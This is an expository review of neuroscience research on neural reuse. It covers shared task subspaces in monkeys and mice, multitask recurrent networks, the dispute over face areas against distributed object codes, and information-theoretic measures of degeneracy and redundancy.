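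### Separate and shared subspaces

Two tasks can share neurons without interfering if they use different patterns of activity across them. Suppose that in task A, a change of colour raises the activity of two neurons, along the direction $(1, 1)$, while in task B it raises the first and lowers the second, along $(1, -1)$. These directions are at right angles, so a readout tuned to one does not respond to changes along the other. In a large population, each task can have its own subspace, like those that Saha and colleagues found in artificial networks.

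With separate subspaces, however, what the animal learns about reading colour in task A doesn't help it in task B. A shared subspace would let the learning carry over, but the tasks could interfere with each other. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) looked for shared subspaces in two monkeys that switched between three related tasks. Each stimulus had a colour and a shape, and the monkey answered by looking at one of four targets.

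| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Lower left or upper right |

C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain areas, 480 of them in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and found neurons with mixed selectivity in every area. They then trained classifiers on the activity in one task and tested them on another. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to identify colour from activity in C2 could also identify it in C1, although the two tasks required different eye movements. A classifier trained to identify the eye movement in S1 also worked in C1.

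During C1, colour appeared in the shared colour subspace about 63 milliseconds before the response appeared in the shared response subspace. From trial to trial, the strength of the colour signal predicted the strength of this response signal, but not activity along the response axis used in C2. The same colour code therefore led to different movements depending on the task.

The monkeys had to infer when the task changed. As they worked out that they had moved from S1 to C1 (with a block of C2 in between), the accuracy of the shared colour classifier rose from 64% to 69%, while shape became harder to decode. Their brains apparently limited interference by weakening information the current task did not need. This kind of adjustment within one population could also produce the voxel patterns that Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues interpreted as a mosaic.

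The eye-movement code carried over between tasks in all five areas. In the frontal eye fields, parietal cortex and temporal cortex, the colour code carried over only weakly and late. In the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, it did not measurably carry over, although the striatum did carry information about colour in a form specific to each task.

The review *Cognitive Control* describes a similar result in people, who can follow a new combination of familiar rules correctly on the first attempt. Classifiers trained on fMRI patterns in the lateral prefrontal cortex recognized the components of familiar tasks in new ones. These studies show that a common readout could work across tasks. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish such usable information from information that the system uses. The trial-by-trial correlations in the monkeys come closer to showing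 use, but the researchers did not disturb the shared subspaces to see whether performance suffered.

### Dynamical motifs in trained networks

Researchers can carry out that kind of test in an artificial network. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks of the sort that neuroscientists give to monkeys. Leaving out noise, the activity $h$ of the units changes over time according to

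$$\tau\,\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \sigma(Wh + Vu + c),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed, $W$ holds the connections between units, $u$ is the input, $V$ holds the input weights, $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The input includes a cue that identifies the current task.

A fixed point is a state in which $dh/dt = 0$, so the activity does not change. It is an attractor if nearby activity moves towards it. The networks used a ring of such points to remember a direction during a delay, with each position on the ring representing one direction. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for a recurring pattern like this that carries out a particular computation. Other motifs separate categories or rotate a stored memory into a form that drives the output.

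To find out whether two tasks shared a motif, the researchers gradually changed one task's cue into the other's and tracked the network's fixed points. One pair of tasks required the network to respond either in the remembered direction or in the opposite one. The memory ring moved smoothly between these tasks without breaking up, which indicates that both used the same ring. For some other pairs, the relevant fixed point jumped. This is weaker evidence that the tasks used separate motifs, because blending the cues differently might have revealed a smooth path.

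An earlier network trained on 20 tasks developed clusters of units whose removal impaired some tasks and spared others, because each cluster implements a motif that only some tasks use. Driscoll and colleagues found that silencing a cluster that rotates the memory towards the output impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Silencing a cluster used to respond in the opposite direction hardly affected tasks that require a response in the same direction.

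The networks could also learn a new task by reusing old motifs. After training a network on the other 14 tasks, the researchers froze all its connections and adjusted only the input weights of one new cue. The network learned to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Earlier training on only two tasks worked about as well, provided that one involved reversing a direction and the other involved remembering one. If the network had not already learned reversal, learning the new task was much slower or failed.

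Whether single units looked specialized depended on the range of activity they were allowed. When units could only have positive activity, each motif mostly occupied its own cluster of units. When activity could also be negative, similar groupings were spread across the units, so examining one unit at a time would have missed them. A researcher could therefore find specialized units in one network and mixed units in another, even though both networks divide up the work in much the same way.

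Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the motifs are modular because the tasks are modular too, assembled from a short list of steps. The results in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) fit this explanation. Its 20 networks, trained on five kinds of choice, used largely overlapping subspaces for four of them and a nearly separate subspace for the fifth, which required memory because it presented the options in sequence.

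### One memory circuit for two kinds of content

Applying one operation to different information would be a stronger form of reuse than reading the same information, such as colour, in two tasks. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) tested for this in mice in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*. A mouse heard two tones, each high or low and each followed by a one-second delay. It then had to lick a spout if the tones matched and hold still if they did not. During the first delay it had to remember a tone, but during the second it could remember only whether to lick. The mice were correct on 76% of trials.

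The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of six mice and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex of four. In the prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to decode the first tone during the first delay could also decode the coming choice during the second delay, and a classifier trained on the choice could decode the tone. The researchers had balanced the trials so that the first tone did not predict the choice. Mice performed better when the two memory codes were more closely aligned. In the parietal cortex, the codes were shared less, and their alignment was not linked to performance.

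The neurons' responses also fell into clusters, four in the prefrontal area and three in the parietal area, rather than forming a random mixture. One prefrontal cluster mainly distinguished the tones while the mouse was hearing them, and another carried information during both delays. Neurons from different clusters were intermingled, so a scanner would not have separated them.

The causal evidence for these clusters comes from recurrent networks trained to reproduce the recordings, in which the researchers silenced individual clusters. Removing the stimulus cluster impaired performance while a tone was playing, and removing the memory cluster impaired it late in the delays. In living mice, the researchers silenced only whole areas, and silencing each one impaired performance at most stages of the task.

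The shared memory code may reflect how the mice were trained. In the first stage, the opening tone was always low, and the mice learned to lick if the second was low too. In the recordings, the code for a low tone lined up with the code for licking, and Osako and colleagues suspect that the early training caused this alignment. If so, the shared subspace may hold something like "low tone, so probably lick" rather than a memory of arbitrary content. They ruled out the licking movement itself as the explanation, but a test with new tones and the opposite early training would be more convincing.

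### Fixed operations or roles that depend on context

If the memory cluster holds whatever the mouse needs to remember, it fits Anderson's early view that a circuit has one working and many uses. Burnston (2016), in *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, calls this kind of position computational absolutism and argues against it. Absolutism assigns each part of the brain a single function. Contextualism, the alternative set out in iCog's *Functional localisation*, still localizes functions but holds that what a part does depends on the context. *Getting over Atomism* adds that neuroscientists should then explain how the brain's organization divides labour differently in each context.

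One argument for contextualism is that a fixed operation has to be very abstract to cover everything a region does. The philosopher Colin Klein, in *Cognitive ontology and region- versus network-oriented analyses*, doubts that such abstract descriptions tell us much about cognition. "Holds information" would describe the mouse's memory cluster, Anderson's storage array for fingers and numbers, and the ring in an artificial network, but it would not help predict which tasks each could serve.

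De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, distinguish weak and strong versions of the view. Weak contextualism, which Anderson could accept, is the claim that the match between brain parts and behaviour varies. Strong contextualism is the claim that the computation varies too, and that even the boundaries of the parts shift with the task. In one of their examples, people watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles, and the tuning of almost every cortical region shifted towards whichever they were looking for. In another, single neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* served sensory or motor functions depending on the worm's behaviour.

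A shift in tuning does not by itself show that the operation has changed. In Tafazoli and colleagues' monkeys, colour was hard to decode during the shape task, but the remaining weak signal still followed the code from C1. An experimenter who measured only how strongly each neuron responded to colour might have concluded that the neurons had taken on a new function, when the same code had only weakened.

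Absolutists and contextualists disagree partly about what counts as the operation. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, the same equation and connections govern every task, which an absolutist could call a fixed operation. But the cue is part of the input, and changing it changes what the network does with the same stimulus, as a contextualist would expect. The absolutist needs to describe the fixed part specifically enough to make predictions.

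A rule estimated from one task would support a fixed operation if it predicted, without refitting, how the same neurons transform their inputs in a new task. Silencing those neurons should also disrupt the same step in both tasks. The classifiers in monkeys and mice are an easier test because they show only that a code carries over, not the transformation. Contextualism would gain support if removing the same neurons caused forgetting in one task and, say, poor colour judgement in another, even when neither task involves the step that fails in the other. Strong contextualism also predicts that neurons that cluster together in one task will regroup in the next. Osako and colleagues identified their clusters from a single task, so their data cannot show whether the memory neurons would stay together in another.

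## Face areas and overlapping object codes in the ventral temporal cortex

The fusiform face area, a small region on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds more strongly to faces than to other things people see. It is the most famous candidate for a brain region with a single function. The best-known evidence for a distributed code, in which a pattern of activity over a wide area represents each kind of object, also comes from the ventral temporal cortex around it. Researchers have argued for about 25 years over which description fits this tissue.

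### A region for faces or for expertise

In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) named a region of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge of the temporal lobe. In 12 of the 15 people they scanned, the region responded significantly more to faces than to common objects. This difference could have reflected a general response to human body parts or living things, so the researchers located the region in individual participants and tried other comparisons. It responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or hands. The result for hands makes a general preference for body parts an unlikely explanation. Frank Tong and colleagues (2000) later concluded that the region is tuned to the broad category of faces.

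Isabel Gauthier proposed instead that the region might specialize in telling apart similar members of any category a person knows well. Faces would fit this account because people usually recognize a chair as a chair but a face as a particular person's, and they have practised recognizing individual faces since birth. Tarr and Gauthier (2000) kept the initials FFA but read them as "flexible fusiform area". In Anderson's terms, the region would have one working, identifying individuals expertly, and recognizing faces would be its most common use.

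To test this, Gauthier and colleagues trained people to recognize greebles, a family of unfamiliar artificial objects (*Activation of the middle fusiform 'face area' increases with expertise in recognizing novel objects*, 1999). Activity in the face area rose with training, though the predicted pattern appeared only in the right hemisphere. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* (2014) lists similar findings for experts on cars, birds, chess and the cartoon characters called Digimon.

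Greebles may activate the region because they look somewhat like faces, a possibility discussed in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result of appropriate expertise training* (2023). That objection doesn't obviously apply to chess or cars. But some of the behavioural evidence for a shared mechanism is fragile. Turning a face upside down makes it unusually hard to recognize, and an early study reported a similar effect for dogs in dog experts. According to *Beyond perceptual expertise* (2013), a later attempt to replicate the result failed.

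Kanwisher and Gauthier disagree about what the region does, but both assign it a specific function. Neither account explains how the brain represents shoes, which have no comparable region.

### Reading categories from patterns of activity

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) proposed that each category produces its own pattern of responses across a wide area of cortex, and that both weak and strong responses carry information. They compared this to colour vision, where a strong response in red-green neurons signals red, but a small response in yellow-blue neurons determines whether the red looks more orange or more violet.

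Six people looked at pictures from eight categories (faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless patterns) in twelve scanning runs. The researchers selected the voxels in ventral temporal cortex whose responses differed between categories. For each category, they estimated one activity pattern from the even-numbered runs and another from the odd-numbered runs, after subtracting each voxel's average response to all categories. They then compared correlations between these patterns. An identification of faces against houses, for example, counted as correct if

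$$r(\text{face}_{\text{even}},\ \text{face}_{\text{odd}}) > r(\text{face}_{\text{even}},\ \text{house}_{\text{odd}}).$$

Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers repeated the analysis with different subsets of voxels.

| Voxels used | Volume (cm³) | Mean accuracy | Faces | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All object-selective voxels | 22.9 | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| All except those responding most to either category compared | 15.4 | 94% | 100% | 90% |
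| Only those responding most to faces | 3.1 | 83% | 94% | 70% |
| Only those responding most to cats | 2.6 | 85% | 96% | 76% |
| Only those responding most to houses | 9.6 | 93% | 100% | 96% |

The second row is the main evidence for a distributed code, because it shows that information about a category extends well beyond the voxels that prefer it. Blurring in the scanner could have carried some signal into neighbouring voxels, so Haxby and colleagues also removed the neighbours. This excluded 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%. The patterns did not merely reflect the brightness or contrast of the photographs, because in data from an earlier experiment with faces, houses and chairs, they could use patterns produced by photographs to identify the category of line drawings, and vice versa.

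The evidence from face-preferring voxels is weaker. Their accuracy for shoes was not significantly better than chance. Each category's score also included its comparison with faces. A dedicated face region should easily distinguish faces from other objects, so the 83% overstates how well these voxels distinguish those other objects from one another.

The voxels that preferred faces were also no better for identifying faces than those that preferred houses or cats. Someone who thinks face perception is localized can explain this without assuming that the house region contributes to it. If that region responds weakly to every face, a decoder can use the consistently weak response to identify faces.

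Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that their account did not explain why brain damage can cause prosopagnosia, a selective loss of the ability to recognize individual faces. Such a selective loss is surprising if the code for faces is so widespread. They replied that the lesions responsible tend to be large, and that nobody had shown that the critical damage was in the small region that responds most to faces.

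### A network without a face module

In 2002 Mona Spiridon and Nancy Kanwisher ran a similar experiment and agreed that category information was widespread. They also tested the 30 voxels most selective for each category. When they scored how well a set distinguished the other categories, they left out comparisons with its preferred category. Only the face-selective voxels distinguished their own category better than they distinguished the others, which Spiridon and Kanwisher took as evidence that faces receive specialized processing.

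Cowell and Cottrell (2013) tested that inference in *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?* by building a model with no special machinery for faces. They used a self-organizing map, a grid of artificial units in which neighbours learn to respond to similar inputs. Each training image first passed through filters resembling those of early visual cortex, which reduced it to a list of 20 numbers, $a$. The unit that responded most strongly then adjusted its weights towards $a$, as did its neighbours to a smaller extent. The weights $w_j$ of unit $j$ changed by

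$$\Delta w_j = \eta\, e^{-(d_j/G)^2}(a - w_j),$$

where $d_j$ is the unit's distance from the most active one, $G$ sets the size of the neighbourhood and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Cowell and Cottrell trained 100 of these networks on six of Haxby's categories and treated the units as voxels. Because the networks had no noise, the original scoring rule gave perfect results every time, so they converted the correlations into probabilities. Only the pattern of scores can be compared with the brain data. Average accuracy was 85.0% with all object-selective units, 85.2% without the units that responded most to the categories being compared, and 81.0% with only the units that preferred faces.

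The networks also reproduced the 2002 result. The 30 units most selective for faces scored 85.4% on faces and between 69.3% and 81.2% on the other categories, and none of the other sets was best at its own category. The advantage for faces came from the photographs, because faces look much like one another and unlike other objects, whereas pictures of scissors or shoes vary a great deal.

Cowell and Cottrell note that their networks cannot rule out a face module. The networks do remove one argument for a module, and they also weaken the inference that there is none, because a single model reproduced the results that the two camps had cited against each other. Comparisons of this kind evidently cannot settle the dispute.

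Decoding can find usable information, in Baker and colleagues' sense, that the brain does not use, so better decoding would not necessarily help. A decoder can identify a shoe from activity in the fusiform face area, but the parts of the brain that recognize shoes may receive no input from that area.

### Recording from face patches and stimulating them

Macaque monkeys have several clusters of face-selective neurons, called face patches, in the inferotemporal cortex, a large region for recognizing objects. Researchers can find the patches with fMRI and record from single cells inside them. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded 310 visually responsive cells in a middle patch called ML and 153 in a more forward patch called AM. About half the cells in each patch met their criterion for face selectivity, a preference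 for faces at least 0.2 times as large as the spread of the responses. The patches therefore also contain many cells with little or no preference for faces.

Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and colleagues (2022) note that even face cells respond to some extent to clocks, fruit and single eyes, which suggests that the cells prefer certain visual features. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) reports recordings from two macaques in which face cells also responded to the part of a scene where a body implied a face should be, even when something else was there. But when an object merely looks like a face, the cells encode its parts more than their face-like arrangement, according to *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024).

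Stimulation experiments support the localizers more strongly. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports that stimulating face-selective areas in primates, including humans, distorts the perception of faces but not of other objects. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) count such experiments among the strongest evidence for modules, along with selective deficits caused by brain damage, magnetic pulses and drugs that silence a region.

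These experiments show that face perception depends on the face areas. The lack of an effect on other objects is harder to interpret, because if the code for a shoe extends over 20 cubic centimetres of cortex, disturbing a small part of it may barely change the shoe's appearance, even if that part normally contributes. The code for shoes could therefore still be distributed and include the face area, but the face area would matter much less for shoes than for faces.

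### Maps of object space

A region can also be specialized without being separate from its surroundings. On this account, the cortex contains a map of object space, whose dimensions are the ways in which all objects vary, and a face area is the part of the map where faces fall.

Researchers obtain such a space from an artificial network trained to recognize objects, usually AlexNet. They pass many images through the network, record the activations in a late layer and find the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The first two separate animate from inanimate things and compact shapes from ones with protruding parts. Bao and colleagues found that the layout of the monkey's inferotemporal cortex roughly follows these two dimensions, and used them to predict the tuning of uncharted regions. The face patches correspond to one quadrant of the space. *A compressed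 hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) reports that cells in this small, non-primate mammal prefer different parts of the same space, including the face quadrant.

Doshi and Konkle (2023) asked whether mapping object space onto a flat sheet is enough to produce face and scene regions. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, they trained a self-organizing map of 20 by 20 units on the activations of a late AlexNet layer. Training made the units cover the range of natural images while keeping neighbouring units similar. The map developed large zones that responded more strongly to animals or to inanimate objects, and others that responded more strongly to big or to small things, much as in human cortex. It also developed compact clusters selective for faces and for scenes. The large zones did not appear when the map used an untrained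 network.

Doshi and Konkle's result shows that smooth mapping can produce face clusters, so evolution did not necessarily have to specify a separate face region. It does not show that human face areas arise this way. Doshi and Konkle do not present their algorithm as a model of how the cortex develops, and the map it produced lacked some known features of the human map.

If face cells belong to a general object space, their weak responses to other objects should be informative. *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (Vinken, Prince and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings of responses to hundreds of objects in and around macaque face patches. A cell's graded responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not account for this, but features learned by networks trained on objects in general did. A face cell's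 response to a clock may therefore come from the same tuning as its response to a face, in which case the cell is not polysemantic.

### Selective units without built-in modules

A map accounts for the location of face cells, but proponents of localization also claim that face regions have a separate function. Prince and colleagues examined whether separate functions could arise in a network with no built-in divisions and no training on categories.

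They trained AlexNet on 1.2 million varied images using contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish individual images without labels. The network receives two altered versions of a photograph, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar representations that differ from those of other photographs. The researchers then searched for selective units using the same pictures and the same kind of statistical contrast that neuroscientists use to find face areas in brain scans.

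Separate sets of units in the trained network preferred faces, bodies, scenes and written words. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The untrained network's preferences were also weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

The researchers next set the activity of each selective group to zero and measured how well a simple classifier could still use the network to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five. For the ten categories that depended most on the face units, accuracy fell by 53.2 percentage points when those units were silenced, but rose by 2.4 points when the scene units were silenced. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen units did not produce such selective losses, which suggests that the network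 had developed parts that could be damaged separately, even though it was trained for one general purpose.

The damage also extended beyond faces. The image collection has no category called "face", and the categories that lost the most accuracy included several dog breeds, seat belts and cradles, the last two because their pictures often include people. The more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more accuracy it lost without them (the average correlation was −0.57). This is some evidence against the idea that weak responses matter as much as strong ones, but Prince and colleagues suspect that it results partly from the network's design, which passes only positive activity from one layer to the next.

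Positively weighted combinations of the face units also predicted the fusiform face area's responses to new photographs, with an average correlation of 0.58. The correlation was 0.32 for a network trained only to tell faces apart. This suggests that the area's tuning reflects the need to distinguish faces from everything else, as well as from each other. But the test used varied natural scenes, which put the network that had seen only faces at a disadvantage.

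### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

Shi and colleagues tested the general-code account directly by measuring how face cells respond to differences among faces and to differences among other objects. Three macaques looked at more than a thousand photographs of faces and 1,392 of objects, each for 150 milliseconds. AlexNet gave every image a position $\mathbf{f}$ in a 60-dimensional object space. The researchers then modelled a cell's response as

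$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f},$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the cell's preferred axis, the direction in which its response increases. They estimated this axis twice for each cell. The object axis came from its responses to non-face objects alone, and the face axis from its responses to faces alone. A cell with one general code should have the same axis in both cases.

The comparison covered 151 ML cells whose face and object axes could both predict responses to images not used in the fitting. Their object axes consistently pointed towards the quadrant of object space that contains faces, so among ordinary objects the cells preferred the more face-like ones, as the general account implies. Their face axes pointed in many directions, and a cell's face axis explained none of the variation in its responses to objects. The same analysis found correlated face and object axes in artificial units built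 with a single axis, so the difference in the cells was not just a failure of the method to generalize from objects to faces.

The axes had looked unrelated because this first analysis averaged activity over 170 milliseconds. When the researchers used windows of 20 milliseconds, the face axis matched the object axis between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. The face axis then changed direction, and in 62% of ML cells it clearly reversed in the two main dimensions of object space. It also reversed in 57% of AM cells, somewhat later. The object axis stayed the same throughout.

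Suppose a cell's axis in those two dimensions is $(1, 1)$, and two faces lie at $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$. In the model, the cell's responses to them are 5 and 4, measured from a baseline. If the axis reverses to $(-1, -1)$, the responses become −5 and −4, so the second face now produces the stronger response. Before the switch, the cell responds more strongly to whatever makes an image look like a face, and afterwards it no longer does. The real cells also became sensitive to finer features, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin.

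Shi and colleagues interpret this as a change from detecting a face to working out whose it is. They used neural activity to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen, and had a face-recognition network match the reconstructions to the right person. Early activity worked better with a few cells, but late activity worked better with many. This makes sense if early responses all encode the same few dimensions, while late responses differ from cell to cell. A decoder trained on early activity failed completely on late activity, and vice versa, whereas the colour code in Tafazoli and colleagues' monkeys carried over between tasks.

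The switch did not depend on how strongly the cells fired. Animal bodies without visible faces drove the cells harder than some faces did but caused no switch, while some degraded faces drove them only weakly and still caused one. Since the switch came later in AM than in ML, feedback from AM probably does not trigger it in ML. The team suspects that local connections do, but team member Doris Tsao told The Transmitter that they lack conclusive evidence.

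Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who did not take part in the study, suggested that the switch might reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience. The monkeys only had to look at the images, so the study has no behavioural evidence linking the late code to recognizing individuals. Many neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for their preferred stimuli, though usually less strongly. If this holds up, the inferotemporal cortex generally switches to specialized codes, and faces are the clearest case.

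### Why the two descriptions are compatible

If a face cell follows a general code at 80 milliseconds and a face-specific one at 130, then it uses both codes at different times, and neither alone describes it. fMRI could not have revealed the change because its signal adds up activity over seconds, so Haxby and colleagues and Kanwisher were both measuring a mixture of early and late responses.

Some of the claims in this disagreement are also compatible. Stimulation results support Kanwisher's strongest claims, about what depends on the face area, and decoding results support Haxby's strongest claims, about where the brain contains information about categories. In Prince and colleagues' network, specialized parts with separate effects on performance coexist in layers that together represent every kind of image. The evidence does count against a module that treats faces separately from the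 first spike, and against a distributed code in which disturbing any part has the same effect.

It is unclear whether the early, general responses of face cells help an animal recognize anything other than a face. Researchers could test this by silencing a face patch for a few tens of milliseconds at a time. If Shi and colleagues are right, silencing it only after the switch should leave a monkey able to report that a face is present but unable to tell whose it is. If silencing it before the switch also made the monkey worse at recognizing clocks or fruit, that would mean the brain uses the overlapping code that Haxby found.

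## Degeneracy and redundancy in brains and neural networks

Silencing part of a brain shows what that part contributes only if nothing else can take over its job. Many biological systems have parts that can substitute for others. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used the term degeneracy for substitutes that differ in structure from the part they replace. Redundancy means that several copies of the same part do the same job.

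Most human genes come in two copies, one from each parent. If the copies are identical and the cell needs only one, they are redundant. Glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, the cell's two routes for processing glucose, are degenerate. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, reports that they can replace each other if necessary, although their overall effects on metabolism differ. Anything that disables one identical copy will usually disable the other, whereas parts that work differently may fail under different conditions.

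Whitacre adds that degenerate parts usually have several functions that only partly overlap, so degeneracy often occurs together with reuse. Suppose one part can do task A or B, and another can do B or C. If demand for C rises, the second part can switch from B to C while the first covers B. Spare capacity for A then helps with C, although no part can do both A and C. Exact copies of a part that does only A could not help with C.

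Requiring degenerate parts to be "structurally different" is a weak condition in biology, because almost any two parts would meet it. Paclet and Duprat (2026) point out in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that no two pools of motor neurons, for example, are identical. They instead propose a functional test, in which degenerate parts produce the same output in one context but different outputs in another.

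Whether a component is dispensable also depends on which output the researcher chooses. Paclet and Duprat discuss a computer model, with 12 neurons and 30 synapses, of the spinal circuit that controls the elbow. Without feedback from the tension sensors in the tendons, the model can still produce smooth movements, though over a narrower range, because feedback from sensors in the muscles is enough. But it never produces the three-phase pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements.

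### Measuring how much parts overlap

In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman defined both terms using mutual information. For a group of elements $A$ and an output $O$, this is

$$MI(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O),$$

where $H(A)$ and $H(O)$ are the entropies of $A$ and $O$, meaning the uncertainty about the state of each, and $H(A,O)$ is the uncertainty about the two together. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If $O$ always copies the coin, the two together also have an entropy of one bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If $O$ is a separate coin, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

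Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it does not show whether $A$ influences $O$, $O$ influences $A$ or something else influences both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into $A$ and measure the mutual information that results, which they write as $MI^P$. For a system $X$ with $n$ elements $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the redundancy is

$$R(X;O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} MI^P(X_i;O) - MI^P(X;O).$$

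The sum adds up what each element conveys about the output by itself, and the last term is what they all convey together. For example, suppose there is no noise and two units always hold the same random bit, which is also the output. Each unit conveys one bit, and so do both together, so the redundancy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the units hold independent random bits and the output consists of both, the redundancy is 2 − 2 = 0.

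The result can also be negative. If the output is 1 only when the two bits differ, neither unit alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it, so $R$ = 0 − 1 = −1. Paclet and Duprat note that $R$ measures redundancy minus synergy, where synergy is the information that appears only when elements are combined. A score of zero may therefore mean that redundancy and synergy cancel out. Bohm, Adami and Hintze point out in *What Is Redundancy?* that some authors use "redundancy" for how different inputs relate to the prediction of the output, while others use it for overlap in what the inputs contain.

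The degeneracy measure also takes account of groups between a single element and the whole system:

$$D_N(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O)\right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right].$$

Here $X_j^k$ is the $j$-th group of $k$ elements, and the angle brackets mean the average over all groups of that size. If information grew in proportion to group size, $k$ elements would convey a fraction $k/n$ of the total. Degeneracy is the sum, over all group sizes, of the average amount by which groups exceed that fraction. With two elements there are no intermediate groups, so $D_N$ is always half of $R$. Three elements are enough to show a difference between the two measures. In the table, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent random bits, and $p$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 otherwise.

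| Units | Output | One unit conveys | Two units convey, on average | All three convey | $R$ | $D_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | $a, b, c$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $a, a, b$ | $a, b$ | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| $a, b, p$ | $a, b$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $a, a, a$ | $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The systems $a, a, b$ and $a, b, p$ have the same redundancy, but $a, a, b$ has lower degeneracy because it loses information if $b$ fails. Any two units of $a, b, p$ determine the whole output, so that system can lose any one unit without losing information.

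However, the measure does not distinguish units with different structures from copies. Three exact copies score 1, the same as $a, b, p$, because the formula does not take into account how the units are built. Three copies that each carried both bits of a two-bit output would score 2, the highest possible value for that output.

This conflicts with the usual description of the measure. Paclet and Duprat write that a fully redundant system is not degenerate, and report that a fully interconnected network in the 1999 paper had high overlap and low degeneracy. A redundant system can score low, but redundancy alone does not guarantee a low score. Units that all affect the output in the same way may convey little information in total, which limits the score. The full procedure also injects independent noise into each unit, so copies stop carrying the same signal during the test.

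Computing the measure for a large network is impractical. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) calculate in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* that a network of 100 elements has roughly $2^{100}$ possible divisions into two groups, more than $10^{30}$. They also note that $R$, as a single number, does not identify which elements are redundant.

Degeneracy scores can mislead even in small networks. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) tested the measure on networks of ten on-off nodes. Cutting connections should have reduced degeneracy, but it raised the score. The researchers suspected that isolated nodes caused the increase, because such nodes stay constant and so resemble nodes with robust output. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered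 the score as expected. Some individual networks also produced negative values for certain group sizes, and the biological meaning of these values is unclear.

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, use both words differently. They treat the brain as a system that infers the hidden causes $s$ of what it senses, starting from prior beliefs $P(s)$ and arriving at posterior beliefs $Q(s)$. Degeneracy is the entropy of the posterior beliefs, and redundancy is the distance the beliefs had to move:

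$$\underbrace{\sum_s Q(s)\log_2\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}}_{\text{redundancy}} = \underbrace{-\sum_s Q(s)\log_2 P(s)}_{\text{cost}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(-\sum_s Q(s)\log_2 Q(s)\right)}_{\text{degeneracy}}$$

Suppose someone lifts a cup, and the prior beliefs give the left and right hands equal probability. If the posterior beliefs are still evenly split, degeneracy is one bit and redundancy is zero. If they settle on the right hand, the values are reversed. When the cost is fixed, redundancy falls as degeneracy rises. Under the 1999 measures, both can be high in the same system, so results under one set of definitions do not carry over to the other.

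### Why single lesions can miss a function

Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea of degeneracy to brain damage in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (2002). If either of two systems is enough for a task, patients who have lost only one can still do it. A researcher who studies single lesions would conclude that neither system matters for the task.

| Damage | Performance if either system is enough | Performance if both are needed |
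|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Normal |
| A only | Normal | Impaired |
| B only | Normal | Impaired |
| A and B | Impaired | Impaired |

Damaging both systems then has a superadditive effect, one larger than the sum of the separate effects. For example, accuracy might fall by 5 percentage points after damage to A, by 5 after damage to B and by 80 after damage to both. Sajid and colleagues describe degeneracy as an explanation for such effects in patients.

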